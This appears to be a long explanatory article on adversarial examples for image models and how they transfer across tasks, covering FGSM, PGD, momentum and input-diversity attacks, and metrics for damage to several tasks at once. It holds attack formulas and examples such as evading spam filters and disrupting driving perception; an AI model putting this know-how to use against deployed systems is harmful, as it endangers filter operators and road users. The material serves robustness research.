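# Adversarial examples that transfer across tasks

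## Adversarial examples and the meanings of transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The input is most often an image, and the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, had recognised correctly and computed a faint change to each. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs printed in the paper as ostriches. Many altered images also misled a second network, even when it had a different number of layers or had learned from different images, which suggested that the defect was not specific to one network.

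Researchers call this carry-over "transfer". In most tests of transfer, the second model does the same task as the first. In cross-task transfer, the task changes as well as the model. An image altered to fool a classifier, or altered with no particular task in mind, may also cause errors in a model that draws boxes around objects or estimates their distance. This matters in practice because many vision systems run several tasks on the same image, and an attacker may be able to disrupt them only through that image.

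### The limit on the change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, and its meaning depends on how one measures size.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. A digital image stores a brightness from 0 to 255 for each colour channel of each pixel, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of these values by up to 8 levels each. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change can be large in one norm and small in the other. If values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white gives the largest possible L-infinity change, which is 1, but an L2 change of only about 1.7. Shifting every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by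 8 levels gives an L-infinity change of about 0.03 and an L2 change of about 12.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes an explanation for why changes as small as 8 levels can fool a competent classifier. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the sum moves by about 47, though no value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine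 Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists several rival explanations and treats the question as open.

### How an attacker finds the change

To build an adversarial example, an attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights and can calculate this directly. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places a range of grey-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without white-box access can still build the example on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and rely on the example transferring to the target model.

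The simplest white-box method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct answer and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how the loss would change with a small increase in each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the sign of each of these changes and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, though the budget was generous, at a quarter of the brightness range.

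Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller portions:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attacker recalculates the gradient after each step. If a step moves a value outside the budget, the projection Π resets it to the nearest value within the budget. In practice the attacker also clips values to the range from 0 to 255.

If two pixel values are 120 and 60, with gradients of +0.002 and −0.4 and a budget of 8 levels, FGSM moves them to 128 and 52. Both move by the full 8 levels, even though the second gradient is two hundred times larger in magnitude, because FGSM uses only the sign. PGD with a step of 3 moves them to 123 and 57, then to 126 and 54 if the signs hold. On the third step the first value would reach 129, so the projection pulls it back to 128. PGD recomputes the gradients at each step, so it can reverse an earlier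 change. If the second gradient has turned positive by the third step, the second value goes back up to 57, whereas FGSM would have left it at 52.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether PGD misses stronger adversarial examples. For individual images from MNIST and from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better examples, which partly explains why PGD became the usual white-box test. However, their evidence concerns classifiers with one loss, so it does not settle how well PGD works when several losses push the same pixel in opposite directions.

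Both formulas apply to any task with a differentiable loss, not only classification. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked object detectors by adding a loss for wrong labels to a loss for wrong positions, so that PGD could succeed by corrupting either the labels or the positions.

### Task scores and shared layers

What counts as an error depends on the task. Two of the usual scores rely on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together. If each region covers 100 pixels and they overlap on 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 33%.

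- Accuracy, for classification, is the share of images that get the correct label.
- Mean average precision (mAP), for object detection, summarises how many objects the model finds and how many of its boxes are false alarms, averaged over object classes; a box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box passes a threshold.
- Mean IoU (mIoU), for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is the IoU of each class's region, averaged over classes.
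- Absolute error, for depth estimation, is the average gap between the predicted and the true distance.

A successful attack lowers accuracy, mAP and mIoU and raises the depth error.

One network can produce several of these outputs. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) describes a typical driving model, trained on the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset. It takes a single colour image and produces one map that assigns each pixel to one of seven classes and another that gives each pixel a depth. In models of this type, most of the computation happens in a backbone, the layers that turn the image into features, which are numerical descriptions of edges, textures and larger shapes. Each task has its own head, a smaller set of layers that turns the features into that task's output. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) calls this arrangement of a shared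 backbone and independent heads the reference form of multi-task learning, and identifies reduced computation as its main attraction.

The image affects the segmentation S(z) and the depth map D(z) only through the shared features z. A perturbation that leaves z unchanged therefore harms neither output, while one that changes z changes the input to both heads, whether or not the attacker intended it. That change may still do little harm to the depth map, because the depth head may rely mainly on features that the perturbation barely altered.

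### What differs between source and target

Several things can differ between the model on which an attacker builds an example (the source) and the model that receives it (the target). Two training runs of the same architecture produce different weights. The architecture, training data or task may also differ. Szegedy and his colleagues tested transfer across training data by splitting MNIST into two halves with no images in common. Some models take a written prompt along with the image, so the prompt may differ too. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) studies images that stay adversarial when the user asks something else about them.

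The terminology is not settled. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) distinguishes cross-model, cross-task and cross-dataset transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) counts a change of task as "cross-domain" transfer, along with changes in meaning, and rates it the hardest setting. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) uses "cross-task attack" more narrowly, to mean harming one task indirectly by attacking others.

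In practice these differences come bundled, and the change of task is not always the one that matters most. Chen and his co-authors compared eleven separately trained models on driving images, six for detection and five for instance segmentation, which outlines each object. They ran 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. Examples that they built on a detector called Faster R-CNN, with a ResNet-50 backbone, had these effects:

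| Target model | Same task as source? | Same backbone design? | mAP, clean images | mAP, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | No | Yes | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin Transformer | Yes | No | 31.8 | 17.0 |

The model with a different task lost 92% of its score, and the model with a different backbone lost 47%. This pair of tasks favours the attacker, since Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra branch for outlines. Even so, an attack need not weaken when the task changes.

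### Three situations under one name

"Cross-task" covers three situations that differ in how much the tasks have in common inside the machine.

Separate models may inspect the same input. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes an image filter for spammers who advertise by posting pornographic pictures with web addresses embedded in them. The filter uses text recognition to find suspicious addresses and a separate detector to find sexual content, and it drops the picture if either model flags it. The two models need not share any weights, so an attack on both has to exploit whatever similarities arose in training. Real attackers may not use gradients. NIST reports a case study of a commercial phishing-page detector that also combines several models, each examining different aspects of an image.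 Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples that attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring.

The driving model with segmentation and depth heads is a different case, in which several heads share one backbone and the overlap is by design. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tabulates driving systems by the tasks they combine, including detection, lane lines, drivable area and depth.

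Unified models share the most between tasks, because they use the same network for all of them and follow instructions to determine which to perform. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) introduced CrossVLAD, a benchmark for attacks on unified models that handle images and text. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 3,000 photographs and four tasks: captioning the image, detecting objects, naming the object in a given region, and locating a named object. The attacker tries to make the model mistake one kind of object for another in all four. The attacker also faces a new uncertainty, since the user may choose the instruction after the attacker has finished the image.

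### When one failure is enough

How many tasks an attacker has to disrupt depends on how the system uses its outputs. The spammer in Lu's example must fool both the web address detector and the sexual content detector with the same picture, because either one can catch it. Likewise, when a face recognition login also uses a liveness detector, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera, an impostor must fool both. But if a car's planner needs a correct depth map to brake and a correct segmentation to stay on the road, an attacker who wants a crash needs only one of them to be wrong.

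Success rates on the separate tasks are not enough to determine which of these attacks would work. If a perturbation method defeats the text check on 60% of pictures and the content check on 50%, both checks could fail together on anywhere from 10% to 50% of pictures, depending on how much the failures overlap. At least one check would fail on 60% to 100%. With the least overlap, the method would get past the filter on only 10% of pictures but cause at least one error on every picture, which is enough to defeat a system that needs every output to be right.

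Attacks differ in which tasks they aim to damage. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack*, consider an attacker who targets several models for different tasks at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* uses a strict standard for classifiers, under which the output of every task must be wrong. Depth estimation also needs a chosen error threshold for failure, because predicted distances are nearly always slightly off. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead aims to ruin one chosen task while preserving the others. Cross-task transfer is undesirable for that attacker because damage to the other outputs could reveal the attack.

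## Why transfer has mostly been tested between models

Most of what researchers know about transfer comes from one kind of experiment, in which they build an adversarial example on one image classifier and try it on another. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, ran a version that later studies followed closely. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes, choosing only ones that all their test networks labelled correctly. They altered the photographs using a surrogate classifier, Inception v3, following the gradient of its classification loss for ten steps and changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels. They then gave the altered photographs to other classifiers. The success rate is the share of altered photographs that a classifier gets wrong.

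Iterative FGSM, essentially the PGD procedure described earlier, fooled the surrogate on every photograph but fooled the closely related Inception v4 on only 22.8%. Single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate less often (72.3%) but Inception v4 more often (28.2%). As Dong and his co-authors raised the number of steps from one to ten, iterative FGSM gradually became less successful against the other networks.

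Attacks that take many small steps can transfer poorly between models, and one explanation is overfitting. Classifiers trained on similar data draw similar boundaries between classes, but each also has quirks that the others lack. A many-step attack tends to find the surrogate's quirks, and an image that depends on them does not fool other models.

### Momentum, resizing and translation

Dong's remedy is MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the iterative attack:

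gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹) )

Here g is a running total of past gradients that starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the total carries over to the next step. Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts all steps on the same scale. The attack reduces to iterative FGSM when μ is 0. Setting μ to 1 worked best in the tests, and makes g the sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

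Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 3, 1, −2 and 2, in some small unit. Iterative FGSM moves the value up, up, down and up. The running totals are 3, 4, 2 and 4, so MI-FGSM moves it up every time. With steps of 1.6 levels, the value ends 3.2 levels higher under iterative FGSM and 6.4 levels higher under MI-FGSM.

Adding momentum to the attack raised its success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and it still fooled the surrogate model every time. Dong and his co-authors think that the steadier direction makes the attack less dependent on the surrogate's quirks. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, that steadier steps produce a larger overall change within the same L-infinity budget, which may itself help.

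Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed a different idea from network training, where random changes to the training images reduce overfitting. Before each step, their diverse inputs method (DIM) has a 50% chance of resizing the image from 299 pixels a side to a random size below 330, then padding it with zeros to 330, with the image placed at random within the frame. The attacker computes the gradient through this transformation, which favors patterns that work at more than one size and position. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and pixel values changed by at most 15 levels, iterative FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 14.8% of 5,000 images. DIM raised this to 35.5%, momentum to 36.6%, and the two together to 63.9%.

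The translation-invariant method (TI) averages over shifted copies of the image instead. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) computes one gradient per step and blurs it. The blur is a convolution with a fixed kernel, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. This is equivalent to averaging the shifted gradients if shifting an image by a few pixels shifts its gradient by the same amount. The attack fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average when it was combined with DIM and built on four ordinary classifiers.

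These gains depend on the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the February 2026 review and benchmark, tests adding TI to MI-FGSM, with the classifier ResNet-50 as the surrogate. TI left the success rate unchanged at 57.9% on the older network VGG-16, lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% on a Swin Transformer, and raised it from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean the input. The gains also depend on the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing stops helping when the surrogate is itself robust to attack.

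None of the three methods requires a classification loss, so the focus on classifiers must have other causes. Momentum would work unchanged with a depth loss, and DIM would mainly need to resize the correct depth map along with the image.

### Why classifiers became the testing ground

Researchers say they study transfer because of the black-box attacker. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey by Yuan, He and colleagues, lists commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others whose users see only the model's output. An attacker could query such a service and train a surrogate model on its answers, but Dong and his co-authors considered this impractical at ImageNet's scale because it takes so many queries. An example that transfers needs no queries. The attacker usually knows which task the service performs and lacks only access to the model, so it made sense to vary the model and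 keep the task fixed.

This does not explain why the fixed task was nearly always classification. The papers do not argue for that choice, but their methods suggest one reason. All ImageNet classifiers choose from the same 1,000 labels, so researchers can use the percentage of errors to compare any attack on any target model. Segmentation, detection and depth estimation do not share a measure like this.

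Shared labels also allow stronger attacks. Dong and his co-authors attacked several surrogates at once by averaging their logits, the raw class scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. Examples built this way on three classifiers fooled Inception v3, which they had held out, 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.9% when they averaged the losses instead. Averaging logits works only if the models have the same list of classes. An attacker who combined a classifier with a depth model could still add up the losses, but would have no common logits to average.

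Convenience was probably another reason. Xie and colleagues point out that all seven networks in their tests were publicly available, so anyone could repeat the comparison.

Competitions then set the format. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference to speed up research on the robustness of classifiers. The organisers ran the submitted attacks against the submitted defences on 5,000 ImageNet-style images. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which describes the winning defence, 91 attacks were designed to produce any wrong label and 65 to produce a particular one. Dong's team won both attack tracks with MI-FGSM. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma and Le, 2018) reports that a second contest kept nearly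 the same rules, and that entrants could build on the first contest's code because its organisers had required open-source submissions.

The 2026 benchmark still uses the format Dong used in 2017, with ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16 levels, and ten steps. It adds most other methods on top of MI-FGSM.

### Early tests across tasks

Researchers knew early on that the task could change too. Yuan and his co-authors ranked transfer in three levels from easy to hard: between copies of one architecture trained on different data, between architectures that do the same task, and between networks that do different tasks. They gave transfer from object detection to semantic segmentation as an example of the third level, for which they knew of no solution.

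Earlier that year, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, had tested exactly this pair of tasks and found partial transfer. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation, relies on a similarity between the two. A segmentation model classifies every pixel, and a detector of the kind they used classifies a large set of candidate boxes. The attack assigns a random wrong class to each pixel or box and minimises this sum over all of them:

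L = Σₙ [ score of the correct class − score of the assigned wrong class ]

At each step it counts only the pixels or boxes that the model still classifies correctly. It stops when none are left, or after 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection.

Xie and his co-authors then tested each perturbation on other models, using 687 images from the PASCAL VOC dataset. The table gives the results for perturbations built on a Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG backbone, with detection measured in mAP and segmentation in mIoU.

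| Target model | Task | Backbone | Score, clean images | Score, altered images | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source detector itself | Detection | VGG | 68.9 | 7.2 | 90% |
| FCN | Segmentation | VGG | 54.9 | 43.1 | 22% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | ZFNet | 56.8 | 55.0 | 3% |
| FCN | Segmentation | AlexNet | 35.7 | 34.5 | 3% |

Changing the task protected the target less than changing the backbone did. The result was similar in the reverse direction, where perturbations built on the VGG segmentation model lowered the VGG detector's score by 18% and the AlexNet segmentation model's score by 5%. This does not fit the ranking in Yuan's survey, but it agrees with the later driving experiment by Chen and his co-authors, in which a shared backbone design also mattered more than a shared task.

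Xie and his co-authors conclude that perturbations are closely tied to network architecture. Similar weights may be part of the explanation. Researchers at the time commonly started both segmentation models and detectors from a backbone trained on ImageNet, so the two VGG models may have had similar features as well as the same design.

The modest losses do not show that transfer between tasks is inherently weak, because Dense Adversary Generation makes very small changes. It stops as soon as the source model fails, and its changes average less than one brightness level. MI-FGSM always takes all its steps, and Dong's tests allowed changes of up to 16 levels.

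Adding perturbations together increased the damage. Xie and his co-authors summed the perturbations from two detectors and two segmentation models and applied the result to a detector they had not used in the attack, which had a ResNet-101 backbone. Its mAP fell from 80.2 to 64.5, whereas no single perturbation brought it below 73.9. The most damaging single perturbation came from a segmentation model, although the target was a detector. This test used only 110 images, and the summed perturbation was somewhat larger than its parts. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because in their other tests, randomly shuffling the rows and columns of a summed perturbation removed nearly all of its effect without changing its size.

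### Where the effort goes now

Nine years later, classification still gets most of the attention. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* covers more than a hundred attacks and sorts them into six groups by what they change:

- how the attacker computes or accumulates the gradient, as in MI-FGSM;
- the image before each gradient calculation, as in DIM and TI;
- the loss, often to disturb the surrogate's internal features (dispersion reduction, a method covered later, is similar in spirit);
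- the surrogate's own layers or training;
- the number of surrogates;
- the source of the perturbation, which a trained generator network can produce directly.

All the success rates in the benchmark are for classifiers. Detection, segmentation and other tasks appear in a short literature overview that gives no scores for them.

Within classification, transfer between models has improved greatly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, iterative FGSM fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, on 7.5% of images. MI-FGSM reached 14.5%, DIM 27.5%, and OPS, the strongest recent attack, 90.6%. OPS averages gradients over many randomly altered versions of the image and the surrogate, so some of this gain probably comes from extra computation.

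The benchmark also casts doubt on some of the progress claimed in individual papers. Variance tuning, a refinement of MI-FGSM, averaged 52.7% over all thirteen test models, including the surrogate, while two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged only 36.3% and 39.9%. The review attributes such results to unfair comparisons, in which papers left out strong earlier methods or compared attacks from different groups. It recommends comparing attacks within a group, since methods from different groups can be combined, and testing them on varied architectures and defences. It also recommends using current model weights, reporting how much computation attacks require, and saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing, because a real attacker has to submit an image with whole-number pixel values.

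Another weakness is that the success-rate formula counts every altered image the target gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong anyway. This may be why even the weakest attacks have a success rate of about 40% against one classifier whose training included adversarial examples. Dong and his co-authors avoided the problem by using only images that every model classified correctly.

These recommendations would make comparisons between classifiers more reliable. None of them calls for testing the same altered image on a second task.

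### What a wrong label leaves unknown

An attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the correct class no longer has the highest score, even if the class that replaces it is similar. ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred breeds of dog, so changing the prediction from beagle to basset counts as a success. The same confusion might not cause an error in a segmentation model with a single class for dogs.

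Even a serious labeling error may leave an object's outline intact. A segmentation model could mark an animal's pixels correctly but mislabel them "cat". Its mIoU would fall, but a robot that only needs to avoid the animal could still locate it. Xie's experiment does not show how often this happens, because both of its tasks assign classes and the attack targeted only those classes, not the position of a box or an edge. Results on classifiers may also be a poor guide to segmentation in general. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), another survey, cites work by Arnab and colleagues, who found that many observations about attacks on classifiers did not apply directly to segmentation.

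Depth estimation is further removed from classification, because a depth map contains no classes. A perturbation that makes a classifier mistake a lorry for a bus would not obviously change the lorry's estimated distance, although it might if both models rely on the same features. None of the experiments described in this section measured depth, so they cannot show whether such perturbations usually change depth estimates.

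A low success rate between models can also be misleading. The perturbations from Xie's VGG detector caused a loss of only 3% on the ZFNet detector, but they lowered a segmentation model's score by more than a fifth. Someone who had tested them only on the ZFNet detector would have judged them nearly harmless to other models.

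## How damage to several tasks is measured

Researchers can catch damage that a test with a single target would miss by filling in a table with one row for each task used to build adversarial examples and one column for each task the examples are tested on. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives results for a small table of this kind. It covers CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and DenseCLIP, an object detector made by training CLIP further. The attacks used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 on photographs from the COCO dataset. Recall@1 is the percentage of images for which CLIP ranks the correct text first.

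| Examples built on | Detection by DenseCLIP (mAP) | Text retrieval by CLIP (Recall@1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 24.0 | 46.2 |
| CLIP, retrieval | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| DenseCLIP, detection | 0.0 | 42.1 |

Each attack ruined its own task and did little to the other. To compare the columns, Liu and colleagues divide each loss by the clean score:

D(s→t) = (mₜ − m′ₜ) / mₜ

Here mₜ is the score of task t on clean images and m′ₜ is its score on images altered to attack task s. Detection lost about 15% of its score and retrieval 9%.

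The paper's "attack success rate" reflects the net change in accuracy, not the share of images on which the attack worked. If CLIP gets 46 of 100 images right before an attack and 42 after it, the attack may have turned four right answers wrong, or it may have turned ten wrong and accidentally corrected six others.

### Counting errors instead of scores

*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* starts from a task's error e, such as 1 − IoU for segmentation or the squared error for depth. Its measure, relative task vulnerability, is the average relative increase in that error:

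vₜ = average over images of [ eₜ(x′) − eₜ(x) ] / eₜ(x)

A value of 0.5 means that the error grew by half. This looks like the same idea as a relative loss of score, but the two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose an attack costs each of two segmentation models 30 points of IoU:

| | IoU before | IoU after | Relative loss of score | Relative rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 33% | 300% |
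| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 75% |

Model 2 looks more fragile when measured by score, but model 1 looks far more fragile when measured by error because it started with so little error.

Comparing different tasks is harder still. The segmentation error cannot exceed 1, so a model with a clean error of 0.5 cannot have a vulnerability above 1. Errors in distance have no upper limit. Under the paper's two strongest attacks, vulnerability stayed near 0.9 for segmentation and ranged from 45 to 378 for finding occlusion edges, the borders where one object hides another. Much of this gap may come from the limit on segmentation error and from a small clean error on edges, so it does not show that edge-finding is hundreds of times more fragile. The measure is safer for comparing two models on the same task, which is how the paper mainly uses it.

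### What an average hides

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, combine all tasks into one number, the average relative performance (ARP):

ARP = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) Σⱼ (−1)^sᵢⱼ · (m′ᵢⱼ − mᵢⱼ) / mᵢⱼ × 100%

N is the number of tasks, and Mᵢ is the number of metrics for task i. mᵢⱼ and m′ᵢⱼ are the values of that task's j-th metric before and after the attack. The exponent sᵢⱼ is 0 if lower values are better and 1 if higher values are better, so damage is always positive. The inner average stops a task with five metrics from counting more than a task with two. Despite the name, a higher ARP means the model performs worse.

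Consider two attacks on a model that estimates depth and segments the image, with one metric per task:

| | Rise in depth error | Fall in segmentation score | ARP | Damage to the less affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 200% | 20% | 110% | 20% |
| Attack 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Attack 1 has the higher ARP, although only attack 2 badly damages both tasks. The formula favours attacks like the first because a score can fall by at most 100%, while an error can rise without limit. In practice, on one of Zhang's three-task models, an attack on depth alone reached an ARP of 106%, against 89% for an attack designed to hurt all three tasks. Judging whether an attack hurts every task requires the separate figures, or at least the smallest of them.

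Zhang and colleagues also measure how far an attack on one task spreads to the others. Their transfer ratio for an attack on task x is

T(x) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ ARP_y / ARP_x, summed over every task y other than x

where ARP_y is the damage to task y alone. If attack 1 targeted depth, its ratio is 20/200, or 0.1. A weaker attack that raised the depth error by 40% and still cost segmentation 20% would have a ratio of 0.5, even though segmentation lost exactly as much. A high ratio can therefore mean that the attack spread widely or that it barely hurt its own target. On Zhang's model with a fully shared backbone, the ratio was 0.46 for an attack on segmentation and 0.15 for an attack on depth. Part of that difference may simply reflect how far depth errors can rise.

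### Failures on the same image

All these measures average over images, but the spammer who has to get past two filters needs both to fail on the same picture. The joint success rate counts such pictures:

J = (1/n) Σₖ S₁(x′ₖ) · S₂(x′ₖ) · … · S_N(x′ₖ)

Sᵢ(x′ₖ) is 1 if the attack succeeds on task i for altered image k and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only when the attack succeeds on every task. *One Object, Multiple Lies* uses this formula in its CrossVLAD benchmark, along with a looser version that counts an image if the attack succeeds on at least three of the four tasks.

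Separate failure rates set only loose limits on J. In the spam filter example, rates of 60% and 50% allowed a joint rate of anything from 10% to 50%. The lower limit arises because the text check still works on 40 of every 100 pictures, so at most 40 of the content check's 50 failures can fall there, and the other 10 must coincide with failures of the text check. If the failures were unrelated, the joint rate would be about 30%. For N tasks with failure rates p₁ to p_N, the limits are

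max(0, p₁ + … + p_N − (N − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, …, p_N)

Adding a third task that fails on 40% of images lowers the range for J to between 0% and 40%. With more tasks, the lower limit is usually zero. Researchers can find J only by running every task on the same altered images, because it can't be calculated from tests on different sets of images.

Attacks with similar average success rates can differ in how often they fool a model on every task for the same image. *One Object, Multiple Lies* reports two attacks on Florence-2, one of its models. One targeted object detection and the other targeted naming the object in a given region. Their success rates averaged over the four tasks were 62.0% and 62.5%, but the first fooled the model on all four tasks for 31.6% of the images and the second for 42.0%.

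The count also needs to exclude errors that the attack did not cause. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against classifiers of radar images, uses a fooling rate that does this for one task:

fooling rate = (images right before the attack and wrong after it) / (images right before the attack)

Suppose a classifier mislabels 30 of 100 images before an attack and 65 after it, including 28 of the original 30. The raw error rate after the attack is 65%, but the attack turned only 37 of 70 correct answers into wrong ones, so the fooling rate is 53%. The fooling rate extends naturally to a joint rate over several tasks if only the images on which every task was right before the attack are kept. These images may be few and unusually easy, so a paper should report how many it kept.

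### Tasks without a natural failure

Many tasks that produce a value for every pixel, including depth estimation, need a chosen threshold before a joint success rate can count their failures. This is partly why *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* avoids success rates.

One of the depth metrics that Zhang and colleagues use counts a pixel as correct if the larger of the predicted and true depths is less than 1.25 times the smaller. For a wall 10 metres away, any prediction between 8 and 12.5 metres passes. Because this metric applies to individual pixels, a joint rate also needs a threshold for the whole image, such as at least half the pixels passing. With that rule, an attack could double the estimated distance of a pedestrian who covers 2% of the image and still count as a failure, because the share of correct pixels would fall by at most two percentage points. If the rule applied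 only to the pedestrian's pixels, the attack would count as a success.

Segmentation has the same problem. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports relatively low pixel success rates for an attack that deletes a single class, because the attack leaves most of the map unchanged. An attack meant to erase pedestrians could therefore erase every one and still score low.

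Object detection has several rules for deciding whether an attack succeeded. *DETOUR* (2026) studies backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, but its definitions also suit adversarial examples. One rule requires every object in the image to go undetected, and another requires only that objects of a chosen class go undetected. If the chosen class is pedestrians and an attack hides every pedestrian in an image but leaves the cars detectable, it succeeds by the second rule and fails by the first.

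A loose enough threshold can make almost any attack look successful, so researchers should choose it before they run the attack and base it on how the system will use the output. For a car, the threshold might be the distance error at which it would brake too late. Plotting the joint success rate over a range of thresholds would show how much the result depends on that choice. Researchers should also run the same test on clean images, because some may already count as successes. In *One Object, Multiple Lies*, up to 2.6% of clean images met the success rule for a single task.

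### Wrong answers that disagree

In an untargeted attack, S is 1 whenever the output is wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants every task to give the same false answer, and S is 1 only when the output matches that answer. For example, if the attacker wants a dog to be identified as a cat, a caption that calls it a horse counts as a success only in the untargeted case. CrossVLAD also requires captions to mention the false object and leave out the true one.

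An attack can heavily damage two tasks and still leave their outputs inconsistent with each other. Chen and colleagues ran PGD on the sum of a detector's loss and a segmentation model's loss. Both models' scores fell substantially, but their outputs disagreed, and stronger perturbations made the disagreement worse. The summed loss rewards any error in either model and has no term that rewards agreement. Such an attack could stop a system from working, but anyone who compared the two outputs could easily notice it.

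Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, tested whether one image could make models give false answers chosen in advance on three tasks. They altered only the pixels along two lines that form an X, about 1% of the image, by up to a quarter of the brightness range. They built the perturbations on a version of CLIP that served as the classifier, then gave the altered images to a captioning model and a question-answering model. They kept 214 of 300 images, excluding those where the clean caption already mentioned the false category or where no suitable question remained.

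| Task | Images with the planned false answer |
|---|---|
| Classification | 177 of 214 (83%) |
| Question answering, at least one planned answer | 9 of 214 (4%) |
| Captioning | 0 of 214 |
| All three | 0 of 214 |

With no joint successes in 214 images, the true joint rate is probably below about 1.4%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. In runs with different settings, however, the attack lowered the consistency of captions, as judged by GPT-4, by up to 58.6 points. The attack therefore looks strong when measured by damage to captions, but it failed to make the captioning model name a chosen object.

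It is less clear why the planned answers failed to carry over. Hu and colleagues built the perturbations on the classifier, while the other two tasks ran on models that the attack had never used. The task and the model changed together, so either change could be responsible.

### Separating the task from the model

Many tests of cross-task transfer have this confound, and some change the data as well. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests universal perturbations, which are fixed changes that can each be added to many images. In one experiment, the perturbations come from models that match images with text on the Flickr30K dataset, and the target is BLIP, a different model that writes captions for COCO images. Every method transferred less well than in the paper's single-task tests. The paper attributes this to differences in data,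 architecture and task, but the experiment changes all three at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

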